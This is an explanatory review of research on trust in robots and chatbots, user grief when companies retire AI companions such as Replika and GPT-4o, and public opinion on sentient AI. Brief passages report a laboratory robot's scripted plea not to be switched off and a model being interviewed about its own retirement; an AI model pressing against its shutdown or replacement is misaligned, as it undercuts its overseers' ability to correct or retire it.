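Students at a university library were more cautious when Washburn and colleagues asked them to follow a robot on a delivery round. The robot stopped at a door marked as an emergency exit with an alarm, and nobody opened the door for it. But the robot only beeped, and several students didn't know what the beeping meant, so they may have been confused rather than sceptical. All three people who saw the robot nudge the door thought it was malfunctioning.

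On another route, the researchers compared a robot that beeped with one that spoke. People thought the speaking robot communicated more clearly and cared more about their interests, but they did not rate it as more trustworthy. People noticed an emergency exit right beside them in none of the 6 trials with speech and in 6 of the 14 trials with beeps. This difference could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, a talking machine could make people less safe by holding their attention, even without making them trust it more.

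People can also comply with a robot they regard as a risk, so a company would be mistaken to count their compliance as trust. Serena Booth, a student at Harvard, had a robot ask to be let into a locked dormitory. People who were alone let it in 19% of the time, and groups did so 71% of the time, according to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school. Washburn and colleagues add that many who let the robot in said afterwards that they had recognised it as a security risk.

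Looking human seems to add little to a robot's power to make people obey. In two experiments in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, a coach urged people to keep practising a visual search task after they had asked to stop. Some continued for up to 11 minutes when a robot urged them to, though people complied less with robots than with a human coach. Compliance differed only slightly between the humanoid NAO and a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner, and between a robot in the room and one on live video. The weak effect of being in the room contrasts with Li's finding that physically present robots are more persuasive.

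### Performance and appearance

Hancock and colleagues pooled the research on trust in robots up to 2010. They separated a robot's performance, such as its reliability and false alarm rate, from its other attributes, such as its personality, proximity and humanlikeness. Some studies measured correlations between these factors and trust (r), while others compared experimental groups (d).

| Factor | Correlation with trust (r) | Effect in experiments (d) |
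|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.34 (5 studies) | 0.71 (2 studies) |
| Other attributes | 0.03 (5 studies) | 0.47 (8 studies) |

The review concludes that performance matters most. The correlations support this clearly, but the experiments support it only weakly, because just two of them varied performance. An r of 0.34 is equivalent to a d of about 0.7, so the two methods give similar results for performance. Their results differ for the other attributes, where the correlational r of 0.03 is equivalent to a d of only 0.06, compared with 0.47 in the experiments. One possible reason is that experimenters make the differences between their robots unusually large. The 0.47 also doesn't isolate the effect of looking human, because the attributes include such things as how near the robot is.

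Nearly all of these studies measured trust once, with a questionnaire after a single interaction. The review therefore shows what affects the trust people report, and Salem's experiment gives reason to doubt that people who report more trust will also rely on the robot more. The 2011 review found little evidence that people's own characteristics mattered, but *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a later update with more studies, found that the person, the robot and the situation all influenced trust.

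Performing well may make a robot seem more human. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) notes that Salem's participants found the working robot more humanlike than the faulty one. If that is common, anthropomorphism and trust are correlated partly because people see machines that work as more humanlike. But Salem and colleagues mention earlier research in which a robot that sometimes made the wrong gestures seemed more humanlike and likeable, so the kind of error probably matters.

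### Seeing a mind in a language model and taking its advice

People form a view of a language model's mind even though it has no body and may have no name beyond its brand. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked whether that view predicts how readily people take the model's advice. In summer 2024, 410 people in the United States answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

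People also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on twenty mental capacities, which fell into two groups much like agency and experience. Capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, averaged 59, and those related to experience, such as happiness and fear, averaged 12. Forty-three percent gave the lowest possible rating for consciousness, compared with 33% in a survey by Colombatto and Fleming a year earlier, though the researchers suspect that the samples differed.

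When the advice contradicted their answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. Among people who saw little or no feeling in it, an intelligence rating ten points higher went with a switching rate about three percentage points higher. People who saw more feeling in it switched slightly less often. This result is much less secure because it barely reached statistical significance in the main analysis (p = 0.042), though the researchers' other analyses supported it more strongly.

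People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious did not take more of its advice. The correlation was −0.10, and the data were about fifty times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was a positive one. The researchers recruited more than the 200 people they had planned because the early results were inconclusive, but it is still unclear whether there is a small negative relationship.

People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25), but they did not follow more of it. Although reported trust correlated with how often people switched (r = 0.41), questionnaires alone would have overstated how much a belief in consciousness affects what people do.

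The experiment can't show whether anyone trusted ChatGPT too much, because its advice was about as accurate as the participants' own answers (62.5% and 62.7%). When two equally accurate sources disagree on a question with two possible answers, each is right about half the time, so switching made little difference to participants' accuracy, which ended at 63.1%. People who received better advice did not follow it more often, but they had no feedback on how good it was.

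In Waytz and colleagues' experiment, giving the car a name, Iris, and a voice raised ratings of how smart it was and how well it could plan. Those traits are close to the capacities that predicted advice-taking in Colombatto and colleagues' study. Both results are consistent with people relying on machines that seem competent, whether or not the machines seem able to feel. But only Waytz and colleagues changed the machine. Colombatto and colleagues compared people who already held different views, and those people may differ in other ways.

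*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (February 2026) argues for a common worry, that misleading users into attributing mental states to a model may lead them to trust it wrongly. The experiment weakens this worry for factual advice, where believing a model is conscious doesn't seem to have that effect. *The Embodied Hijack*, a review from August 2026, cites the experiment as direct evidence that different beliefs about a model's mind affect trust differently. That describes the pattern fairly, but the evidence is only correlational.

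The worry may be more justified for personal advice. Colombatto and colleagues note that a capacity for emotion may matter more when people ask about relationships or mental health, as many users of companion chatbots do. More frequent users of such chatbots attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took less of its advice about populations. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that presenting a model as a companion changes which mental capacities people attribute to it, so companies can influence these beliefs through marketing. An experiment that presented a model as either a friend or a tool and had it give advice about a divorce or a medication would test the case regulators care about most.

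### From trust to pressure on policy

Trust could increase or reduce public pressure to regulate AI. If people rely too much on a machine and someone gets hurt, the public may demand that companies disclose more or limit humanlike design. If people are merely comfortable with a machine, they may see less need for anyone to oversee it.

In at least one case, harm involving a machine has led to government action. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the person at the wheel was watching television on a phone. Arizona's governor immediately suspended testing, and public opinion of the technology worsened, as Washburn and colleagues recount. The driver had relied on the car far too much, and the case shows that over-reliance can change policy quickly. But there is no sign that a humanlike design encouraged the driver's over-reliance, so the case isn't evidence that names,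 voices or faces cause it. The governor also stopped tests rather than requiring disclosure or a different design.

There is less evidence that comfort weakens oversight, and it comes mainly from the crash in Waytz's simulator. Afterwards, people rated how responsible the car, its designers and the company were, and whether the car should be destroyed and its engineer and company punished. They blamed both self-driving cars more than the ordinary one, but the extra blame was about a third smaller for the car with a name and voice (d = 0.44 between the two self-driving cars).

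A company would no doubt welcome that effect, and General Motors partly funded the research. But the other driver had clearly caused the crash, so it was reasonable not to blame Iris. If Iris had caused it, people might have blamed it more because it seemed able to anticipate what was coming. Wanting less punishment after an accident is also different from wanting fewer inspections beforehand. To find out whether people who trust a machine more also want less regulation, researchers would need to survey them about both trust and regulation.

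The harm route therefore has better support, but the experiments suggest that requiring machines to disclose that they are machines, a popular remedy, would do little about over-reliance. Disclosure would not have helped anyone in Robinette's or Salem's experiments, because people already knew they were dealing with a robot, and many had seen it fail. People doubted a robot when it made an obvious error at the moment they had to decide, such as pointing to a blocked room or bumping into a door. Requiring machines to signal when their advice is unreliable would fit this evidence better, though none of these experiments tested such a requirement.

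## What happens when companies retire or change systems that users are attached to

Most people in the experiments had spent less than an hour with their machine. When a company withdraws a robot or chatbot, its customers may have talked to it every day for years, and they can cancel subscriptions, sign petitions and complain to regulators. Real withdrawals therefore show whether attachment leads to pressure on policy, and whether companies give in to it.

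### Robots whose makers stopped supporting them

Sony sold the robot dog Aibo from 1999 to 2006 and stopped repairing it in 2014. Some owners turned to A-Fun, a company of former Sony engineers, which kept their dogs working with parts from Aibos that were beyond repair. From 2015, a Buddhist temple east of Tokyo held funerals for these donor dogs before the engineers took them apart. Sony launched a new Aibo in 2018, but there is little sign that the mourners influenced its decision.

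People can be devoted to a robot without thinking it has a moral claim on them. In their 2003 paper *Hardware Companions?*, Friedman, Kahn and Hagman analysed posts in online Aibo forums. About 60% of the writers described Aibo as having mental states, but only 12% wrote as if it had moral standing, for example as if it deserved respect or had rights.

Later social robots depended even more on their makers, because much of their software ran on company servers. Jibo, a talking tabletop robot, went on sale in 2017. Its maker soon ran out of money, and in 2019 the robots played their owners a farewell message announcing that the servers would shut down. In December 2024 Embodied, which made Moxie, a $799 children's robot, announced that it was closing because a funding round had failed. It gave parents a letter to help them explain to their children why Moxie would stop talking. Embodied later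 released software that let technically skilled owners run Moxie from a computer at home.

Customers had little leverage in these two cases because threatening to cancel subscriptions doesn't work on a company that has already run out of money. But customers still had their robots, and someone other than the maker could sometimes get them working again.

### Replika after the update

Replika is a companion chatbot that the company Luka sells by subscription. In 2023, Luka changed how the companion behaved but kept the service running. None of the switching-off experiments tested this kind of change.

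*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how users reacted when their AI companions changed. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, Replika's maker, tightened its age checks and also removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote of rejection and heartbreak, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had joined before February go back to the old version.

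The researchers analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Posts rose from 93 a day before the change to 374 a day after it. Software that classifies tone rated about 25% of the earlier posts and 38% of the later ones as negative. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and posts containing terms linked to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in Replika and 40 to losing it altogether.

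People who were content with the update had little reason to post, so these figures don't show how common the distress was. To test whether such a change causes mourning, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some imagined that their companion had become cold and rejected them, and others imagined that it had not changed. Half of each group read that the company would let users return to the earlier version. The table gives their average ratings, on a 100-point scale, of how much they would mourn the original companion.

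| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back reduced people's sense of loss but did not remove it. When nothing had changed, offering that option made people mourn slightly more, perhaps because it led them to suspect a hidden difference.

Users can also mourn a companion when an update improves it. In an experiment with 302 users, mourning averaged 14 when the companion stayed the same and 21 when it became better at understanding language. Average mourning reached 40 when the update let the companion talk to thousands of people at once and fall in love with hundreds of them, although participants agreed that this version was technically more capable.

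De Freitas and colleagues explain these results by *identity discontinuity*, the feeling that the companion you knew is gone even though an app with the same name still responds. In another of their experiments, people thought a companion's identity had changed more when it turned cold than when it lost its facial expressions, which suggests that manner matters more than looks. Ru (2026) proposes in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* that shared history gives some features much more weight than others, so a company could preserve most of a system and still destroy what its user recognised. Nobody has tested this theory on robots that people have lived with for years.

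Other companion services have produced similar reactions. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared several disruptions and found that users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts immediately after a disruption began. The increases in grief, stress and suicidal expression were larger when the company had removed features that supported the relationship. The study measured what people wrote and did not diagnose them. A systematic review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, cautions that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion chatbots as a clinical disorder.

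The Replika case also shows that attached users and regulators can want opposite changes. Italy acted to protect children, and Luka responded with a change that upset adults in other countries, who then pressed for fewer restrictions. They directed their anger mostly at the company, which could give them what they wanted without any change in the law.

### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released the language model GPT-4o in May 2024. It was a general-purpose model, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, marked the launch by tweeting "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with his AI assistant. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

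On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. During the launch presentation, OpenAI staff had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some users complained about broken workflows, while others felt bereft. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

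OpenAI reversed the decision within days. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* says it took less than 24 hours, the campaigners say 48, and Platformer dates the announcement to three days after the removal. The model returned only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Altman wrote that it had been "a mistake" to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their workflows. He was less sympathetic towards emotional reliance. In an 8 August interview described in Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, he attributed users' resistance to wanting a "yes man".

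The dispute continued while GPT-4o was available. In late September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Users who had won GPT-4o back could therefore lose it during the conversations in which they valued it most. The campaigners' *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), a partisan source, says Altman promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal and said in October that there were no plans to retire GPT-4o.

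OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it had previously restored the model because some paying users needed time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It argued that newer models now let people adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

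A petition to keep the model had passed 13,000 signatures by 2 February, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and had 21,900 a few days after the retirement. The campaigners also demanded that OpenAI apologize and publicly release the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. They threatened to cancel their subscriptions en masse and called on the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving consumers. OpenAI retired the model on the planned date.

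In the laboratory, a scripted plea led some people to leave a robot switched on. GPT-4o's users protested its retirement without such a plea. The campaigners claim that in the model's last weeks OpenAI even instructed it to describe the move to a newer model as positive. If so, users protested even though the model's replies were reassuring about the change.

### Grief, work and the loss of choice

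*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written from only 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work; 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion named Rui that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. More than half of the posts fitted none of the researchers' categories.

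Lai argues that the loss of choice, rather than grief or inconvenience, was the deciding factor in turning complaints into a collective protest. She searched the posts and found that 28% of those with words about losing a choice also made claims about rights, consent or fair treatment, compared with 15% of the others. The language of grief and friendship had no clear link to mentions of losing a choice.

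The difference came from the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Sixteen of these (52%) made claims about rights. The 41 posts that described the loss of choice more mildly made such claims no more often than posts that mentioned it barely or not at all. With only 31 posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds, and some of the posts may come from the same people. The two measures are also close in meaning, since someone who writes that a company forced a change on her has nearly made a claim about consent already.

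The campaign's press release stretches the result much further, claiming that a user whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance and that Lai proved the uprising to be mathematically predictable. Everyone in her sample was already posting under the campaign's hashtag, so the study can't show what made people join. Lai reports only an association and calls the evidence for a threshold suggestive.

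Wu followed the hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them into categories Wu had defined. About 22,900 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
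| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personalised support and shared working history | 11% |

Most of these reasons concern what users lost or what the company owed them. None of Wu's categories is specifically about harm to GPT-4o, although posts about such harm could fall under social ethics. Some of the posts Lai quotes mention killing or cruelty, but the campaign's formal demands are the kind that wronged customers would make. Moral concern for the model may have motivated some protesters, but the protest can be explained without it.

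When a company withdraws a model, users can also see how dependent they have become. In interviews reported in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), one user described a companion "being ripped out of my arms" when the model changed. Another said her biggest concern was emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and in the same answer complained that GPT-5 had no warmth. Someone like this might sign a petition to keep a model and also support rules against designing models that create this dependence.

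### Does attachment make people reject regulation?

For *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts from the first two days after GPT-4o's removal. He classed 78% of the 74 Japanese posts as expressing attachment, compared with 38% of the 76 English ones. He attributes the gap to culture, suggesting that Japanese users describe themselves more through their relationships, while English speakers turn to protest, irony and jokes. The posts came mostly from one platform and he did not adjust for who wrote them, so the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how they used ChatGPT.

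The paper's subtitle refers to evidence on how attachment affects "regulatory acceptance", but Naito didn't measure anyone's views on regulation. He reasons that people who see a model as a partner will experience a safety update as losing someone close, and that regulators therefore have limited time to act before attachment spreads. The Replika case gives this argument some support, since its users fought a restriction that began with a regulator. But the GPT-4o campaigners asked regulators for help. Attached users seem to oppose rules that take their companion away and welcome rules that would stop a company from doing so.

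Naito also misreports how closely the coders agreed. He and a language model, GPT-5, sorted the posts separately and disagreed on 18% of them. He reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, but kappa discounts the matches expected by chance, so it must be lower than the raw agreement of 82%. Given how often each category appears in the final results, it was probably nearer 0.7. That is still decent agreement, and the disagreements could not explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

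### Whether the newer models had lost their empathy

Many protesters called GPT-4o's successors cold. If the newer models were less empathetic, OpenAI could have met part of the protesters' demand by fixing them. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, through 14 scripted conversations on topics such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to an AI. They ran each conversation five times per model, and an AI judge scored the resulting 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

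| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models recognised danger significantly more often, but they also gave significantly more advice that they should have left to professionals. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

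Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misidentified what had changed. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that people remember its occasional moments of striking insight. Their data offer little support for this, because o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's and it inspired no such movement. They reply that few consumers talked to o4-mini, which is fair but leaves their explanation untested.

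The test is also a weak check on what users felt. The instructions told every model to "be warm", which could hide the difference people complained about. The researchers reached the models through the API, OpenAI's interface for developers, and Wu reports that OpenAI never published a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, not the model paying protesters were being moved to. The scoring system belongs to the first author's company, and nobody has yet checked it against human experts.

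The results make it less likely that the newer models had become worse at acknowledging feelings in general, but they don't show that users imagined the change. People in the Replika experiments mourned a companion even though it had improved, and a new model can seem unfamiliar to users even if its responses are just as kind as the old one's.

### How many people 0.1% is

OpenAI supported the retirement with its figure of 0.1%. To turn a share into a number of people, we multiply it by the number of users it refers to. OpenAI wrote of "users" choosing GPT-4o "each day" without defining the group. Platformer put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and the campaigners use a figure of about 800 million. If OpenAI meant all of those:

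0.001 × 800,000,000 = 800,000 people a day

PiunikaWeb takes the figure to mean 0.1% of daily users, which would be 400,000 people if half of ChatGPT's weekly users open it on a given day. A daily count misses anyone who chose GPT-4o only on other days. If each GPT-4o user chose it on two days a week, 400,000 a day would mean 1.4 million people over the week.

The campaigners object that the published figure is a share of all users, including hundreds of millions on the free service who could not choose GPT-4o. This is a good objection, because counting people who could not select the model lowers its share. OpenAI's statement doesn't give the share among subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, there would be 40 million subscribers, and 800,000 people would be 2% of them, which is twenty times the published share but still a small minority.

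Some claims on the other side look inflated. PiunikaWeb cites a report that 47% of paying users named access to GPT-4o as their main reason for subscribing. Under the same assumption, that would be about 19 million people, which is hard to reconcile with how few users selected the model.

The number of people who campaigned was far smaller still. The petition's 21,900 signatures equal about 3% of 800,000, and some signatories may never have used GPT-4o. Only 6,270 accounts wrote the posts that Wu collected over eight months, though those posts drew 58 million views. A company can therefore call a group negligible while journalists, just as accurately, call it as large as a city's population. Legislators probably care more about how many of these people live in one place and would vote on the issue, and the group was spread across the world.

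### What companies now do with retired models

OpenAI still retires models quickly. It withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after release. GPT-5.1 was one of the models whose personality OpenAI had improved in response to GPT-4o's users. Business and education customers can turn on older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that those models remain available through the API. But Wu reports that OpenAI removed the version of GPT-4o closest to the one in ChatGPT from the API four days after the retirement, and that the newest fixed copy available dates from November 2024.

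Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone further. In November 2025, it committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its preferences before retiring it, and to write a report on the model. On 2 August that year, days before GPT-4o's first removal, about 200 people had held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3 models that Anthropic had shut off. They gave eulogies and finished with a mock resurrection ritual.

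In a trial of the interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its own retirement, according to an Anthropic passage reproduced in *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* (Kellogg, 2025). Its answers also included a request for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Such answers depend on training and on how the interviewer asks the questions, so they are poor evidence of what a model wants, if it wants anything.

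Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full deprecation process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but, contrary to its usual practice, kept it available to all paying users. It also gave the model a weekly newsletter for its essays. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* lists the company's reasons as user demand, safety and uncertainty about whether models have moral status.

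The policy was still in force in August 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its guide for developers, repeats the commitment to preserve weights and adds that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again, but sets no date. Anthropic calls keeping the weights a "small and low-cost first step", and it continues to retire models to free capacity for new ones. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the measures as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but wrote that much remained to be done to preserve access.

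When one company makes a concession, users can press others to do the same. A second petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), cites "the Anthropic Precedent" in asking OpenAI to preserve its models. It claims that Anthropic recognised users' bonds with models as morally relevant. Anthropic's policy is more modest where it describes costs to users, referring to people who "value" particular models.

### What the pressure achieved

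| Decision | Apparent effect of users' pressure |
|---|---|
| Sony ends Aibo repairs, 2014 | None on the decision; owners found other repairers |
| Jibo's and Moxie's makers close, 2018–2024 | None on the closures |
| Luka removes erotic roleplay, 2023 | Reversed for existing users after seven weeks |
| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, August 2025 | Reversed for paying users within days |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o, February 2026 | Delayed by about six months, not prevented |
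| Anthropic retires Claude Opus 3, January 2026 | Probably helped keep it available to paying users |

The best evidence that pressure caused a reversal is from August 2025, because OpenAI says it restored GPT-4o after feedback from paying users. By February, OpenAI had given notice and could point to new settings for warmth, and most people had moved to other models. Any of these could explain why a larger petition achieved less. According to Wu's count of posts, the protest was most intense around the final retirement, so strength of feeling alone doesn't predict whether a company will yield.

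Users won concessions when they were paying customers and the company could still afford to serve them and could easily undo the change. Companies made all of these concessions without a new law. The concessions also favoured paying users, as one would expect if the companies feared losing revenue more than they feared regulators.

People grieved for the chatbots even though none of them had a body. Laboratory evidence that people respond more to a robot in the same room would have been a poor guide to these reactions. Months of conversation seem to have mattered far more than physical presence, and a ten-minute experiment cannot reproduce them.

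GPT-4o's lack of a body did change what users could do about losing it. An Aibo owner could take the robot dog to an engineer or a priest. ChatGPT users had their old conversations, but the model existed only on OpenAI's computers. Some built their own versions, as *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports. A homemade version can imitate a style, but an OpenAI developer has explained that a model's character changes randomly with every training run, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. Only the original weights would bring back the same model, which is why the campaigners asked for them.

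A chatbot's end is also less clear than a robot's. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes the grief as ambiguous, because a companion that seems dead to its user may still be technically accessible. If a company retires a model but keeps the weights, the user loses access just as if the model had been deleted, but the company could still bring it back, so the user has something to campaign for. A promise to keep the weights may therefore prolong the pressure to restore a model.

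Naito argues that if companies deploy robots on a large scale, and people become at least as attached to them as they did to GPT-4o, regulation may become unenforceable even sooner. The robot cases so far can't test this, because Aibo, Jibo and Moxie had far fewer users than ChatGPT and their owners were reacting to commercial decisions, not safety rules.

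## Whether seeing a mind in AI changes which policies people support

Few people campaigned for GPT-4o, and they made the kind of demands that wronged customers make. Most voters have never grown attached to a chatbot, but they elect the lawmakers. Researchers have asked the public what a *sentient* AI, one that can feel things like pleasure and pain, would deserve. They have also tested whether reading about such an AI changes which laws people want.

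### Respect, rights and a ban

The Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group, runs a national survey of Americans called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience, or AIMS. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports one survey from 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 people in all. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, 38% supported legal rights for it and 69% supported a ban on developing it.

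These three figures come from two separate surveys. The first two are from the main 2023 survey, in which 61.5% supported the ban. The 69% is from a survey of 1,099 other adults that summer. The eight-point gap is too large to explain by chance. Respondents in the second survey also answered questions about human extinction and bans on AI smarter than humans, which may have made them more cautious by the time they answered the question about this ban.

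The percentages also leave out everyone who chose "no opinion". Pauketat (2022), in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, gives the numbers needed to put them back for 2021. That year 57.7% of people with an opinion supported the ban, and 16.9% of the sample had no opinion:

0.577 × (1 − 0.169) ≈ 0.48

So the apparent majority was slightly under half of all adults. Much of the support was also mild. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the separate 2023 survey, where the average answer on banning sentient AI was 4.82 on a scale from 1 to 7, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

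### Why the three views fit together

In the main 2023 survey, at least about a third of people supported both respect for sentient AI and a ban on it, since the two percentages add up to 132.6%. This figure is approximate because different people answered "no opinion" to each question. Support for legal rights and support for the ban add up to only 99%, so those totals alone don't prove that anyone supported both.

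The views are consistent because the ban is about whether to create sentient AI, and the other two questions are about how to treat it once it exists. Someone can oppose breeding dogs that struggle to breathe and still think the dogs already born deserve kindness. A person might want the ban for the AI's sake. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on work that could create artificial suffering, and Bullock and colleagues say his proposal helped inspire their questions about bans. Another person might support the ban out of fear and think respect is simply good manners, and the surveys don't separate these motives.

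Respect requires very little effort, whereas legal rights would bind companies and courts. That difference may be enough to explain why nearly twice as many people supported respect as supported legal rights.

A more mundane explanation is that some people agree with whatever statement they read. Bullock and colleagues' survey allows a rough check because it included one statement supporting regulation that slows AI development and another opposing it. Agreement averaged 4.90 with the first and 3.40 with the second, which would have averaged 3.10 if people had been perfectly consistent. The tendency to agree therefore seems real but small, at least on that question.

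### What forecasters expected

In March 2022, before the first results came out, Pauketat asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict five of them. Between 30 and 47 people answered each question. The table compares the median forecast on four questions with the public's answers. The last column counts people with no opinion as not agreeing.

| Statement in the 2021 survey | Forecast | Agreed, of those with an opinion | Agreed, of everyone |
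|---|---|---|---|
| Support a global ban on developing sentient AI | 24% | 58% | 48% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AI | 15% | 37% | 32% |
| AI welfare is one of today's most important social issues | 4% | 30% | 27% |
| AI may harm future generations | 66% | 69% | 63% |

The forecasters did well on fear of AI. They also came close on the fifth question, whether AI could ever be sentient, predicting that 39% would say yes when 35% did. They were badly wrong about what people would endorse, and leaving out "no opinion" explains only part of the error. The institute's own researchers also predicted too low more often than too high, with 18 of 77 results above their predicted range and six below it.

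Only 18% of people in the same survey thought that sentient AI already existed, so at least 9% of adults called AI welfare one of the most important issues in the world without saying that any AI was sentient. They may have meant something else by "welfare", or given the statement little thought. The forecasters therefore didn't necessarily misjudge the public. Their forecasts may be a better guide to how many people would vote on the issue than to how many would agree with a survey statement about it.

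### Who answers online surveys

Many psychologists recruit participants through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. In late 2024 the institute gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 Prolific users and to a national sample of 1,099 adults recruited by Ipsos and other polling companies. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found significant differences between the two samples on 82% of the questions, even though they had paid for Prolific's "representative sample" option. In the national sample, 66% supported the ban on sentient AI, compared with 57% on Prolific.

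Prolific users also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. They were more educated and more liberal, and 64% of them had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the national sample. But the differences the researchers measured explained only 4% of the gap in moral concern and 8% of the gap in caution about sentient AI. So researchers can't correct a Prolific sample just by giving more weight to people who resemble the rest of the country.

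In the main AIMS survey's national samples, support for the ban rose from 58% in 2021 to 61.5% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The institute ran another AIMS survey in 2025, with a supplement, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports no results from either.

The wording of a question can matter even more than the sample. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults on Prolific in May 2024 about AI with "subjective experience", meaning that it perceives and feels. 31% agreed with a government ban on such systems and 41% disagreed. Support was 26 points higher among the Prolific users surveyed later that year, who were asked about a *global* ban and given a different definition of the AI. If opinions shift this much with the wording, people probably haven't held them for long.

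### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues used four experiments to test whether seeing a mind in AI causes people to want different policies, which surveys can't show. They varied what participants read about an invented AI assistant called Corion. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came in, but the version without feelings noticed nothing. The autonomous Corion could switch itself on and stop its calculations to read about wind, while the non-autonomous one stayed off until someone needed it. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped.

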